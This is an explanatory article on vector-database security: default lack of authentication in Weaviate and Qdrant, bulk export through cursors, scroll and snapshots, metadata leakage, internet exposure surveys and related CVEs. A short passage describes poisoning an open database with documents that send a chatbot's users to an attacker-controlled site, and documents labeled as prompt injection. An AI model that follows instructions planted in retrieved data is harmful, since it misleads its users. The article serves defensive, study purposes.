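# Security misconfigurations in vector databases: unauthenticated access, bulk export and revealing metadata

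## What a vector database holds and who can reach it

A vector database, or vector store, finds records with similar meanings by comparing lists of numbers. Companies use them mainly to let language models draw on private documents such as contracts, support tickets, manuals and medical notes. Chroma, Weaviate, Qdrant and Milvus are open-source products that anyone can install on their own server. Pinecone is a service that its maker hosts for customers, and pgvector is an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database.

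A vector database usually stores readable copies of documents alongside the numbers computed from them, so an unauthorized person who can query the database can often read the documents too. In 2024, the security company Legit Security searched for exposed servers and found private email conversations, financial records and job candidates' résumés in databases open to anyone, as it reported in *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services*. Its researchers needed no exploit, because most of the products come with a web page or programming interface for reading and exporting data. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, included *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. The category is still in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM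 applications*.

### From a document to an answer

Suppose a fictional firm, Brenna Pumps, wants a chatbot for its sales staff. Such chatbots usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant stored text and gives it to a language model before the model answers. The security company Trend Micro compares the vector database to a librarian who picks out the right books and highlights the relevant passages, and the language model to a researcher who writes from them.

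One of the firm's files is a draft contract renewal for a customer, Calder Dairy. A program splits the file into passages of about a paragraph, since a whole contract covers too much to match a narrow question well. It sends each passage to an embedding model, which returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage and often has several hundred or a few thousand entries. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then stores the embedding, or vector, in the database with a payload, which is everything else in the record. The payload is usually the original text and its metadata, descriptive fields such as file name, author or customer number. Each record, made up of a vector and its payload, belongs to a collection, a named set comparable to a table in an ordinary database.

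Months later a salesperson asks the chatbot what discount Calder Dairy gets. The application runs the question through the same embedding model and sends the resulting vector to the database, which looks for the closest stored vectors. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers divided by the product of their lengths. In an example with two-number vectors, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. An unrelated passage at (−0.8, 0.6) scores −0.28. The database returns the few records with the highest scores, and the application gives their text to the language model along with the question.

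The comparison works only if the same model produced all the vectors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that changing the model invalidates every earlier similarity without any error message, and recommends storing the model's name and version beside each vector. This is sensible, but it adds another field to the payload.

This is how the Calder Dairy record might look:

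| Part of the record | What the database holds | Can a person read it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | 0.021, −0.114, 0.087, … 0.046 (1,024 numbers in full) | No |
| Text | "After the seal failure in March, Calder Dairy gets 12% off its 2027 service contract. Do not offer this rate to other customers." | Yes |
| File path | /sales/contracts/2027/calder-dairy-renewal-draft.docx | Yes |
| Author | J. Okafor | Yes |
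| Customer number | C-08831 | Yes |
| Access group | sales-managers | Yes |

Everything except the vector is plain text. The file path alone shows that Calder Dairy is a customer, that its contract is up for renewal and that the terms are still in draft. Attackers can also recover approximate content from embeddings, so the vector is still sensitive after the text is removed.

The access group "sales-managers" is a string stored in a record, and it restricts access only if the database or the application compares it with the identity of the person making the request.

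### The ways in

Most vector databases run as servers that listen on numbered ports, so one machine can offer several services. The query port carries searches, reads and writes. Qdrant uses port 6333 for web-style requests and 6334 for a faster protocol between programs, while Milvus uses 19530. An administrative port serves monitoring, maintenance or traffic among the machines of one cluster. Milvus has a management port at 9091, and the machines in a Qdrant cluster talk to each other on 6335. A firewall rule that covers only the query port does not restrict access to the administrative port. According to Qdrant's *Security & Access Control*, all of Qdrant's ports use the same network address unless the operator changes it, so the internal port is reachable wherever the public one is.

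A web interface lets a person do in a browser what programs do through the ports. Qdrant serves its dashboard on the query port, and visitors can use it to list and search collections, run commands and upload snapshots, which are complete copies of a collection. Zilliz's *Milvus WebUI* describes a management page built into Milvus. Attu, a separate browser tool for Milvus, runs on its own port, so an operator who installs it has another port to secure.

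Developers usually connect an application to the query port through a client library, code that handles the connection once it has the server's address and usually a key. Both can end up in configuration files and source code, and anyone who copies them can connect in the same way. Some products can also run without a server. Qdrant, for example, offers an edition that runs inside the application's own process and stores its data locally. This leaves no query port to expose, but the files on disk still need protecting.

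The last way to reach the database is through the application. A Brenna salesperson reaches it only through the chatbot, which connects with its own key. If the application passes on nothing about the user, the database receives the same request whether a director or a trainee typed the question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that an access decision made at this point carries through to every answer the model generates from the results.

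### Authentication, authorization and network restriction

Authentication checks who is making a request, authorization checks what that caller may read or change, and network restriction limits which machines can reach the server. Any one of these controls can fail while the others still work. Qdrant gives operators a separate setting for each: a key that callers must present, narrower keys that allow only reading or only certain collections, and the network address the server listens on.

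In November 2024, Trend Micro found a group of Weaviate servers where network restriction had failed or had never been set up. A little over 40 of them were reachable from the public internet but still required authentication. A stranger could send a request to one of these servers, but authentication blocked it before any check of what the caller was allowed to do.

Authentication can fail even when the network rule and authorization both work. This would happen if a temporary worker at Brenna Pumps copied the chatbot's key from a shared script and used it from a desk in the office, because the server could not distinguish the worker's requests from the chatbot's. The network rule would correctly allow the requests, since the office is an allowed address, and authorization would limit the damage, since the key can only read one collection. Keys do leak, and Legit Security found some for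 Pinecone among a couple of dozen secrets on exposed servers running Flowise, a tool for assembling language-model applications.

OWASP describes an authorization failure in which several groups share one vector database and a query from one group's language model returns another group's records. This can happen without an intruder, because the database has no rule, or the wrong rule, about which records belong to whom. Each group is a tenant, the term for a customer or group whose data should stay separate from others' on a shared server. Some products give each tenant a named partition, some treat the tenant as an object in its own right, and pgvector relies on PostgreSQL's existing permissions, which can apply to single rows.

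### Three misconfigurations

Unauthenticated access is the simplest misconfiguration in the documented cases. The server answers requests that carry no credentials, so anyone who can reach it over a network can use it and, in the worst cases, write and delete data. An operator may have allowed this for a test and forgotten to change it, or may never have known that authentication was an option. Others leave a server open on purpose because they assume a private network protects it, but AI agents have weakened that assumption.

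Bulk export means reading all or most of a collection, either by paging through it or by downloading a snapshot or backup. Administrators need it to move data and recover from failures, but a chatbot searching 40,000 passages needs only the five or ten nearest to a question. Leaving bulk export open to callers who need only search is a misconfiguration. Even careful administrators can easily make this mistake. Qdrant's documentation, for example, lists searching, paging and downloading a snapshot as separate actions, but none of its key levels, such as read-only, read-write and full management, grants search alone.

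The remaining misconfiguration is returning more metadata than the caller needs. To answer the question about Calder Dairy, the chatbot needs the passage and perhaps a file name to cite. If the application requests the whole payload and forwards it to the user's browser, anyone who inspects the traffic can read the author and customer number, even though the page doesn't display them. Operators can request or store fewer fields. The survey *SoK* (2026), on privacy in RAG systems, recommends redacting sensitive information before indexing it. This protects the information even if every later control fails.

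Requiring a key fixes only unauthenticated access. Anyone with a valid key may still be able to page through the collection, and will receive any fields the application doesn't filter out. On a server that requires no key, the other two misconfigurations make little difference because a stranger can already read everything.

### Settings, defects and insecure defaults

A misconfiguration is a problem in the operator's settings, which the operator fixes by changing them. A vulnerability, in the narrower sense common among software developers, is a defect in the code that exists however carefully the operator configures the software. To fix it, the developer has to issue a corrected version and the operator has to install it.

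Usage varies, however. Scarfone and Mell (2010), in *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, apply the word "vulnerability" to software flaws, security settings and the misuse of legitimate features. They class a problem as a bad setting if changing the setting affects only security, and as feature misuse if the change also turns off something useful. By that test, a server that runs without authentication has a configuration problem. Bulk export looks more like feature misuse, because it has legitimate uses and becomes dangerous when the designer has trusted that anyone who asks for a full copy is entitled to one.

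When a defect becomes public, it normally receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability and how much harm would follow. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, labels scores of 9.0 and above critical. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26190*, for example, covers a flaw in Milvus, scored 9.8, that let the management port answer requests without authentication. Small differences in score mean little, and Scarfone and Mell warn that 4.8 and 5.1 may not differ in severity at all, given the margin of error in the measurements behind them.

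An insecure default falls between misconfiguration and vulnerability. CIRCL's *CWE-1188*, an entry in a standard list of software weaknesses, defines it as an insecure default that the installer or administrator is meant to change. It looks like a misconfiguration because the operator could have changed it, but also like a defect because the developer shipped it that way and every operator who does nothing inherits it. The categories overlap in the Milvus flaw, which OSV's *GHSA 7ppg 37fh vcr6* (2026), its record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, labels as both missing authentication and an insecure default.

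Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, organizations that assign CVE numbers should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially when a default is surprising or allows direct exploitation. They may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, and they should not count well-documented changes that an authorized user made as vulnerabilities. The program acknowledges that these decisions are complicated and more likely than others to lead to disputes.

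Qdrant states in its documentation that a self-installed server has no authentication and may be open to the whole internet until the operator acts. This default is clearly documented, so the exception could apply. But it also lets anyone who reaches the server use it directly, which is a reason to call it a vulnerability. Developers can argue for open defaults because they let a newcomer start the software and try a search at once. Scarfone and Mell acknowledge that the most secure settings can make software unusable. The argument is strong for a laptop but weak for a server that holds customer records, and the same installation package is often used for both.

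A scanner that only compares installed software versions with a list of CVEs won't flag a fully updated database that its operator has left open. In November 2024, Trend Micro knew of no CVEs for Chroma itself, but in the same search it found Chroma servers that responded to requests from anyone on the internet.

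## How many vector databases are open to the internet

Surveys since 2024 have found a few thousand vector databases that anyone on the internet could reach, and several hundred whose contents anyone could read. Most of the figures are for Chroma. Surveys that covered Qdrant and Milvus describe open servers but give no totals for either product.

### How a survey works

A surveyor first needs a list of candidate servers. A common source is Shodan, a search engine that contacts public internet addresses and stores the responses. Scanning them is feasible because IPv4, the older of the two internet addressing systems, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. The surveyor searches the stored responses for a product's signature, such as a port number, a page title or a characteristic line of text.

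The security company Intruder searched for servers by name instead of scanning IP addresses. When a website's owner obtains a security certificate, the site's name goes into a public log, and Intruder searched such logs for names that began with "ai", "llm" and similar words. It collected just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services, and called this only a slice of what exists. The method misses any server with an uninformative name, but it can find servers that respond only to requests that use the right name, which a scan of IP addresses would miss.

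The next step is to check that each candidate really runs the software, which can shorten the list a lot. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from Trend Micro's TrendAI research group, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues used Shodan to look for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. They found nearly 230,000 servers that seemed to host it at some point between the beginning of September and mid-December 2025, but only about 113,000 gave the expected answers to basic status queries. The others may have gone offline, moved to a new address or never run Ollama.

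For a vector database, the surveyor then requests a list of collections without credentials. If the server doesn't require authentication, it returns the list, which may be empty; otherwise, it rejects the request. If there are collections, the surveyor can request records from each and check whether the server returns any.

One scan can therefore produce several different counts. Suppose Brenna Pumps puts a Chroma server online. The server is reachable from the first day, whatever its settings. If it has no authentication, it is also open, even while empty. It starts to leak when the firm loads its first document, and the severity depends on whether that document is a sales brochure or the Calder Dairy contract. Headlines about "exposed" databases can refer to any of these stages.

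### The first counts, in 2024

Legit Security's researchers used search tools for internet-connected devices, checked whether each popular product's servers required authentication, and tested whether they could extract the data. They found private emails and résumés. This finding was public by August 28, 2024, the date of the OECD's AI incident register entry *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024).

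The researchers found about 30 servers with signs of corporate or private data. A Weaviate database belonging to an engineering services company held its private emails, and a Qdrant database at an industrial equipment company held customers' personal details and purchases. They could also have changed or deleted data on some servers, including one that held patients' information for a medical chatbot. The researchers contacted many of the owners, most of whom then blocked access.

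Legit Security found 30 open servers with private data on them but did not publish how many servers it examined, so the count cannot be turned into a rate. It also leaves out open servers with nothing private on them, which makes it a poor baseline for later surveys.

Trend Micro published broader counts in November 2024. It confirmed about 240 Chroma servers on the internet and reported that only around 40 required authentication. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 40 are among the 240. If they are, about 200 of 240 servers (83%) were open; if not, about 240 of 280 (86%) were.

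Trend Micro's breakdown by software version suggests that the second reading is correct. Trend Micro reported just over 70 Weaviate servers without authentication, in addition to about 40 that required it. The Weaviate counts by version total 71, which matches the open servers alone. The Chroma counts total 241, so if Trend Micro compiled both lists in the same way, all of the roughly 240 Chroma servers were open. The choice of reading changes the number of open servers by 40 but hardly changes the share.

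By the same calculation, a little under two thirds of the Weaviate servers were open. That share is lower than Chroma's, but it is based on only about 110 servers.

Trend Micro did not establish how much of this data was sensitive. It reported that a visitor could list the collections on an open Chroma server, but it used its own installation to test whether stored documents could be read. Its figures therefore describe access settings, whereas Legit Security's figure of 30 is based on what the databases contained.

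### Chroma in 2025

UpGuard (2025), a company that sells security monitoring, found 1,170 Chroma servers on the internet in April 2025. It requested a list of collections from each server, then the data in every collection. It got data from 406 servers, or 35%. The rest either returned an authentication error or contained no data.

The remaining servers include any that require authentication and any that are open but empty, which will leak data as soon as their owners add a document. In April 2025, 35% of the servers were leaking data, but the share without authentication could be anywhere from 35% to almost 100%. If Trend Micro's lower figure of 83% still held, about 970 of the 1,170 servers would have been open, and more than 550 of those would have been empty. UpGuard does not separate the two shares when it states in a chart caption that about a third of the servers allow anonymous,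 or unauthenticated, access. The true share must be higher if any of the empty servers were open.

UpGuard found that people mainly used the 406 open servers for simple experiments, without much unique data. The number of collections gives a rough idea of how seriously someone used a server. 60% of the databases had more than one collection, which suggests that the owner had gone beyond the default setup. 32% had five or more, and the highest number in any database was 4,315.

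Some servers clearly supported real chatbots. Several held descriptions of apartments and hotels in and around India, which the owners presumably meant to be public. Another held customer support conversations and seemed to belong to a search-marketing service for online shops. The most notable leak, from the chatbot company My Jedai, included personal information about people who make designs for the graphics company Canva.

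Even the hotel databases, whose contents were already public, needed protection, because a stranger who can read an open Chroma server can often write to it as well. In a demonstration, UpGuard removed correct documents and added ones that sent a chatbot's users to an attacker-controlled site. A count of leaking servers leaves out this risk.

Girnus and colleagues reported a higher figure for the end of the year, 2,500 Chroma servers. The counts for Chroma look like rapid growth until one compares what each covers:

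| Period | Survey | Chroma servers | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Trend Micro | About 240 | Confirmed servers, most or all of them open |
| April 2025 | UpGuard | 1,170 | Reachable servers, including those that refused access |
| April 2025 | UpGuard | 406 | Servers that returned data without credentials |
| September to mid-December 2025 | Girnus and colleagues | 2,500 | Servers that appeared in Shodan's data during the period |

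The number of exposed Chroma servers very probably grew, as UpGuard also concluded, but the table does not show a tenfold increase in a year. A total gathered over three and a half months includes servers that were online for only a week, and it may count a rented server twice if its address changed. Girnus and colleagues also did not report how many of the 2,500 servers lacked authentication.

Their data suggests that exposed servers stay exposed. The average age of the Chroma servers closely matched the age of the software on them, which means that most owners had installed it once and never updated it. The most common version at the end of 2025 dated from January. Owners who have not updated a server for months are unlikely to have rechecked its access settings.

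Girnus and colleagues also examined what the servers held. To limit the intrusion, they had a language model on an isolated machine sort a sample of documents into categories such as personnel data, pricing and strategy. They discarded each document immediately and kept only the labels. Personally identifiable information was among the ten most common categories.

However, nobody can check the labels. The model used categories that weren't on the original list, and the researchers had to match them to the list without being able to refer to the text. They advised readers to take the results with "a large pinch of salt". They were more concerned by a few dozen documents that the model labeled as prompt injection, meaning text that an AI model receives as data but follows as an instruction. If the labels were right, someone may already have been tampering with open databases. The documents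 could also have belonged to a malicious application, or been articles about prompt injection that the model mislabeled.

### Qdrant, Milvus and the surveys of 2026

For the other self-hosted products, the 2026 surveys provide better evidence of what open databases contain than of how many there are. Orca Security investigated public servers running several products, including Weaviate, Milvus and Chroma, and reported that "multiple" servers required no authentication. It did not publish a count or the dates of its scans.

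Orca Security found more serious exposures in them than UpGuard's hotel listings. The databases held national identity numbers, home addresses, cloud access keys, patients' diagnoses and photographs, and facial recognition records linked to employee profiles. One database of support tickets contained working passwords for customers' accounts on other services. Orca Security told the affected organizations and the national computer emergency teams. Its results show that some open vector databases hold sensitive data, but not what proportion do, which could be one open server in ten or one in a thousand.

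LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) also gives no figure for exposed vector databases, although it gives figures for some other systems, such as more than 300 exposed industrial devices found within hours of starting one scan. LeakIX continuously scans IPv4 addresses for exposed systems, including Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus. Its database checks connect to each server and query it, which is more reliable than reading the name and version that a server sends. In February 2026, LeakIX described an open Qdrant server with more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining.

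Larger numbers circulated in the fall of 2026, but they covered much broader categories. In *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, Paganini (2026) reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2%, about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate. These endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests, may be model servers, agents' control panels or databases, so the total is not a count of vector databases.

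The 2% doesn't apply to them either, because the use of authentication differs greatly between kinds of software. In November 2024, Trend Micro found more than 3,000 open Ollama servers and only eight that required authentication, while over a third of the Weaviate servers it found required it. Ollama, a model server, has no built-in authentication, so its operators have to put another program in front of it to add it. A survey that includes many model servers could therefore report a very low share of systems with authentication, even if every database in the sample required it.

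The biggest count comes from Censys (2026), a company that scans public IPv4 addresses and sells tools for finding exposed systems. In a preview of its annual report, it counted over 294,000 addresses with an exposed AI tool, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) gives the final report's lower figures as 267,915 servers in July 2026 and 164,088 the previous October.

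Both totals were about a tenth lower in the final report than in the preview, even though the final report covered 44 products instead of 43. The growth rate barely changed, from 61% to 63%, which suggests that the trend is more reliable than the totals. Censys did not explain the change in its AI figures, but it had revised its count of industrial systems after a closer inspection showed that some were probably not real. Decoy servers, which researchers put online to observe attackers, are a known source of such errors.

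Hinton mentions that this total includes vector databases, but they can only be a minority of it. Nearly 114,000 of the servers ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that more than 54,000 were control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people connect to their personal accounts. If few machines run more than one of the products, roughly 100,000 servers remain for the other 42 products. Sabin also notes that the findings do not show whether the systems are vulnerable.

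### What the counts leave out

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measure. Legit Security, Trend Micro, Orca Security and Censys sell security products, and LeakIX charges for its fuller results. They have a reason to choose alarming examples and to say "exposed" instead of a more exact word. This doesn't make the counts wrong. UpGuard explained its method well enough for another surveyor to repeat it, and its misleading caption makes the problem look smaller. Orca Security's account is harder to assess, because it gives no numbers to check and goes on to recommend the company's own product.

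ThaiCERT's *Publicly Exposed MongoDB Databases at Risk of Data Deletion and Ransom Extortion* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Flare, which found more than 208,500 reachable servers running MongoDB, an older, widely used general-purpose database. About 3,100 of them, or 1.5%, had no protection. That is several times the 406 Chroma servers that returned data to UpGuard, but a much smaller share of the reachable servers. Exposed vector databases are still rare by comparison, but they are much more likely to be open.

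Some products hardly show up in such surveys. A server with pgvector looks like any other PostgreSQL server from outside, and a surveyor would normally have to log in to learn that it stores vectors. Trend Micro suspected that a larger number of vector stores might be hidden in this way. Pinecone's customers use a key to connect to addresses that the company runs, so one customer's mistake does not add an open server to the internet. The danger with Pinecone is a leaked key, which a scan of addresses cannot detect.

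The largest gap in these counts is databases on private networks, which internet scans can't reach. A firewall that blocks outside traffic hides a database from the surveyor, whether or not the database has authentication. If Brenna Pumps ran its Chroma server without a key on the office network, every employee and program on that network could read the Calder Dairy contract, but the server would not appear in any of these counts. Nobody has published a comparable survey from inside company networks, where the surveyor would need each company's permission.

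## Weaviate and Qdrant: reading out a whole collection

Anyone who can reach a newly installed Weaviate or Qdrant server can copy everything on it, because neither product requires credentials until the operator turns authentication on. Internet scans have found open servers for each product. Authentication keeps strangers out, but a read-only key is still enough to copy a whole collection from either product.

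### What a new installation allows

Weaviate allows anonymous access by default, according to its *Environment variables reference*. The server assigns requests without credentials to a user called "anonymous", who can read, change and delete data unless the operator has limited that user's rights. In *Authentication*, Weaviate nevertheless strongly discourages anonymous access except for development or evaluation.

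Newer versions of Weaviate leave several administrative functions off by default, but a new server still serves its documents to anyone who connects. Version 1.37 introduced a way to export whole collections and 1.37.1 a connection for AI agents, both of which the operator must enable. Version 1.37.9 added a switch, also off by default, for debugging functions on port 6060 that never require authentication. In earlier versions, operators had to disable profiling (a tool for measuring performance) or block the port to prevent access to these functions.

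Another default lets code on any website send requests to Weaviate from a visitor's browser. Suppose Brenna Pumps has a Weaviate server on its office network with anonymous access and no public address. If an employee opens a malicious web page, code on the page could query the server through the employee's browser, unless the browser blocks the connection.

Qdrant also starts without authentication, and it listens on all of the machine's network interfaces. Successive versions have given operators more ways to restrict access:

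| Qdrant version | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1.2.0 | An administrator key and encrypted connections |
| 1.7.0 | A read-only key |
| 1.9.0 | Keys limited to particular collections |
| 1.17.0 | An audit log, off by default |
| 1.18.0 | An optional key check on the port that a cluster's machines use among themselves |
| 1.19.2 | A separate network address for that internal port |
| 1.20.0 | The internal key check on by default |

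None of these versions changed what a stranger can do on a new server. Even the internal key check has no effect until the operator sets a key, though it does close a gap in clusters that already had a key. As late as June 2026, Qdrant warned in its documentation that keys never protected the internal port, so operators had to block outside access to it themselves. Clusters on older versions still depend on a firewall to keep outsiders from reaching that port.

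Both companies turn authentication on in their hosted services, though this did not prevent a breach of Qdrant's.

### Turning authentication on

To block unauthenticated access to a Qdrant server, the operator sets an administrator key in the configuration file or an environment variable, which Qdrant reads at startup. Every request must then carry a key. Qdrant also recommends binding the server to the local machine during development and to a private network interface in production. Without encryption, anyone who can read the traffic can copy the key from a request.

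To block unauthenticated requests to Weaviate, operators need to disable anonymous access and enable another authentication method. Weaviate's *Security Checklist* tells operators to set anonymous access to "false", but this may do nothing on its own. In a support thread, *Anonymous Auth disabled, but still allowing unauthenticated requests (k8s weaviate deployment)*, an operator had turned off every authentication method, including anonymous access, and the server still answered requests that had no credentials. Someone who looked at the code explained that the program treated a method the operator had turned off the same as one nobody had configured, so with no other method enabled, it fell back to anonymous access.

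The operator must therefore also enable API keys or OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in through an outside identity provider. Weaviate's example configurations change both settings, so an operator who copies one avoids the problem. The problem affects operators who change only the setting whose name describes what they want.

A wrong value could have the same result. Weaviate reads "on", "enabled", "1" and "true" as true and every other value as false, so an operator who writes "yes" to enable API keys leaves them disabled. If the operator has also turned off anonymous access, the fallback described in the support thread would open the server again. Weaviate also ignores a misspelled value in the setting that makes a server read-only, leaving the server writable without warning.

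The configuration file can be misleading, so operators should test the running server by sending it a request without credentials from another machine. A correctly configured Weaviate server rejects the request with a 401 error.

### What "read-only" means

Qdrant's read-only key covers the whole server. To limit a caller to certain collections, the operator issues a token that lists the caller's rights and is signed with the administrator key. The server checks the signature on each request. If the token doesn't specify an access level, Qdrant grants full control, which is a dangerous default for anyone who writes tokens by hand.

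The administrator key also needs more protection than an ordinary password, because anyone who copies it can create new tokens without contacting the server. Changing the key invalidates every token signed with it, so the operator then has to reissue the legitimate ones.

Before version 1.29 introduced roles, a Weaviate user could have only full access, read-only access or no access. Weaviate's *RBAC Overview* describes separate permissions for reading objects (Weaviate's word for records) and for managing backups. Operators can limit either permission to named collections, and can also limit reading to named tenants. A user without a role can do nothing. However, a role can't take away what another role grants, so an administrator who wants to block a user from a collection has to check all of the user's roles.

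The older scheme remains available, and Weaviate's *Authorization* includes an example that gives anonymous users read-only access. This prevents them from changing or deleting the data, but anyone who can reach the server can still copy it. Roles don't work with anonymous users, so an operator who adopts roles also has to require a login.

### The interfaces for copying a collection

Administrators may need to read out a whole collection to move data, recover from failures or change the embedding model. When they change the model, a program has to read every stored text, compute a new vector for it and save the result.

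Weaviate's *Read all objects* describes a cursor for copying or moving data. The client requests a batch of objects, then sends the identifier of the last one to get the next batch, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the collection. Each batch includes the payload by default, except for links to other objects and binary data such as images, and the client can request the vectors as well. In a collection with several tenants, the client has to name one tenant at a time, but it can first request a list of their names.

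Weaviate also caps how many results a caller can retrieve by paging through a search. The cap is meant to save memory, not to prevent bulk export. According to a reply in the forum thread *Getting all items with filter?*, the server first builds the whole list of matches in memory and could crash if the list were too long. The cursor follows the objects' own order and needs no such list, so it can continue past the cap.

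Qdrant's equivalent, scroll, also reads a collection page by page. Both interfaces require only read permission. Weaviate's permission to read objects covers both searching for a few and listing them all, and Qdrant allows scroll at every key level.

Snapshots and backups copy the stored files instead of returning records one page at a time. A Qdrant snapshot is a file that the caller can download through the query port. Weaviate writes its backups to a folder or cloud storage that the operator has configured, so a caller who starts a backup also needs access to that storage to get the data. Weaviate's collection export, which is still a preview feature, works the same way and produces files in Parquet, a common format for data analysis. According to Weaviate's *Collection export*, these files contain the identifiers, vectors and properties, and callers need the permission for managing backups.

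| Function | Where the data goes | Is read-only access enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaviate cursor | To the caller | Yes |
| Weaviate backup | To storage that the operator configured | No, the caller needs permission to manage backups |
| Weaviate collection export | To storage that the operator configured | No, the caller needs permission to manage backups |
| Qdrant scroll | To the caller | Yes |
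| Downloading an existing Qdrant snapshot | To the caller | Yes |
| Creating a Qdrant snapshot | To the server's storage | No, the caller needs write access to the collection |
| Restoring a Qdrant snapshot | Into the database | No, the caller needs full control |

Routine snapshots in Qdrant are risky because a read-only key can download existing snapshots, even though it can't create them. If a scheduled job creates a snapshot every night, anyone with the key can download the latest. An old snapshot may also contain records that the operator has since deleted from the collection. A key limited to one collection can download snapshots of that collection but not of the whole server. Operators can reduce the risk by moving finished snapshots to separate storage and deleting them from the server.

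Anyone who can read the storage holding a Weaviate backup can read the backup, even if the database itself requires a key, because the database's permissions don't apply to the finished files. According to Weaviate's *Backups*, a backup also includes the database's users and roles unless the administrator excludes them, and the server stays available while a backup is running. Users would therefore probably not notice an unauthorized backup.

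On a new Weaviate server, an unauthenticated user can read a whole collection with the cursor, but can't use backups or collection export until the operator enables them. On a new Qdrant server, an unauthenticated user can scroll through a collection or create and download a snapshot.

### How long a copy takes

A collection of one million records, each with a vector of 1,536 numbers and one kilobyte (1,000 bytes) of payload, holds about 7.1 gigabytes of data. At four bytes per number, the vectors take up 1,000,000 × 1,536 × 4 bytes, or about 6.1 gigabytes, and the payloads add 1 gigabyte.

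A connection of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second would transfer the whole collection in about nine and a half minutes. Vectors account for 86% of the data, so a thief who wanted only the documents could leave out the vectors and finish in 80 seconds. These times ignore server delays and the extra space that some formats need. If the server sent each number in a vector as ten characters of text, the full copy would take about 22 minutes, but the documents alone would still take 80 seconds.

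The copy also takes few requests. It needs 1,000 requests at 1,000 records per page, or 10,000 at the Weaviate Python library's default of 100 objects per page.

Now suppose that the caller can only search, and that each search returns the ten closest records. Even if no record ever appeared twice, the caller would need 100,000 queries to see all million. In practice, many results would repeat. If each query returned ten records at random, the share of a collection of N records that a caller had seen after q queries would be about 1 − e^(−10q/N). For a million records, this gives:

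| Queries | Share of the collection seen | Time at ten queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% | 2.8 hours |
| 230,000 | 90% | 6.4 hours |
| 460,000 | 99% | 12.8 hours |

Real searches don't return records at random. Some passages match many questions and others almost none, so the last part of a collection would probably take longer to retrieve than the formula suggests. But a caller who can add filters could avoid most of the repetition by excluding records already seen.

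Limiting callers to search therefore means that a full copy takes at least 100 times as many requests as paging through the collection. It also gives the operator time to notice the copying. If 100 employees each ask a chatbot ten questions a day, 100,000 queries equal 100 days of normal use. A limit of one query a second would raise the theoretical minimum time for a full copy from under three hours to 28 hours, and employees would be unlikely to notice the limit.

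The protection is much weaker for small collections. A caller could see about 90% of a collection of 40,000 passages in 9,200 random queries, which takes 15 minutes at ten queries a second. The protection also depends on the limit of ten results per query. Weaviate returns ten by default, but a caller can request more, up to a maximum that the operator sets. If that maximum were 10,000, a caller could read the million records in as few as 100 searches.

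A limit on search results gives almost no protection against someone who knows what to look for. A single question about Calder Dairy's discount returns the contract, and a few dozen searches for passwords, salaries or diagnoses may find the most damaging documents in a much larger collection. To prevent this, an operator has to control which records each caller can search.

Neither database can limit a key to searching, so the operator has to put a program between users and the database. The program holds the key, accepts only questions and sets the number of results itself. It can be the chatbot's own server, as long as that server doesn't forward other requests. Users then can't use the cursor or scroll, but anyone who steals the program's key and can reach the database still can.

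Qdrant's audit log can help detect such a theft. It records the type of each request, the collection and the caller's network address, but not how many records the server returned. The type alone is often enough, because a chatbot doesn't need to scroll through a collection or download a snapshot, so a single request of either kind under its key deserves attention. The log identifies individual callers only if they use tokens, so applications that share one key are hard to tell apart. By default, Qdrant keeps only the seven most recent daily files, so if a theft is discovered two weeks later, the server may hold no trace of it.

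### Defects in export and administrative functions

Database export and administration functions often read and write files on the server, and they have repeatedly had defects that let callers reach files outside the database. Some of these defects let callers with limited rights do much more than the operator intended.

One was in a Qdrant function that changes how the server keeps its logs. Qdrant let the caller choose any file to write to. According to OSV's *GHSA-f632-vm87-2m2f* (2026), the server checked that the caller had a valid key but not that the key allowed changes to the log settings. A read-only caller could therefore add text to arbitrary files on the server. The record rates the severity of the flaw, CVE-2026-25628, at 8.5 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25628 Detail*, the flaw was present from version 1.9.3 until version 1.16.0 fixed it.

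In almost all of those versions, then, the "read-only" limit applied to the collections but not to the machine. An operator who had followed all of Qdrant's advice on keys would still have been vulnerable to any colleague or program with a read-only key. On a server without a key, a stranger could have carried out the same attack.

One earlier defect in Qdrant's snapshots, CVE-2024-3829, published in June 2024, affected the function that restores a collection from a snapshot. A snapshot is an archive of files and can include symbolic links, which point to other places on the disk. The restore function followed these links without checking where they led, so someone who supplied a manipulated snapshot could read or overwrite files elsewhere on the server. Qdrant fixed this in version 1.9.0.

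GitLab's *qdrant has arbitrary file write via `/logger` endpoint* also lists a related flaw in snapshot uploads from the same period. The collection name in the request determined where Qdrant saved the file, so a specially written name could direct it to another folder. Today only callers with full control can upload or restore snapshots, so far fewer people would be able to exploit a similar mistake, although this restriction has no effect on a server without authentication.

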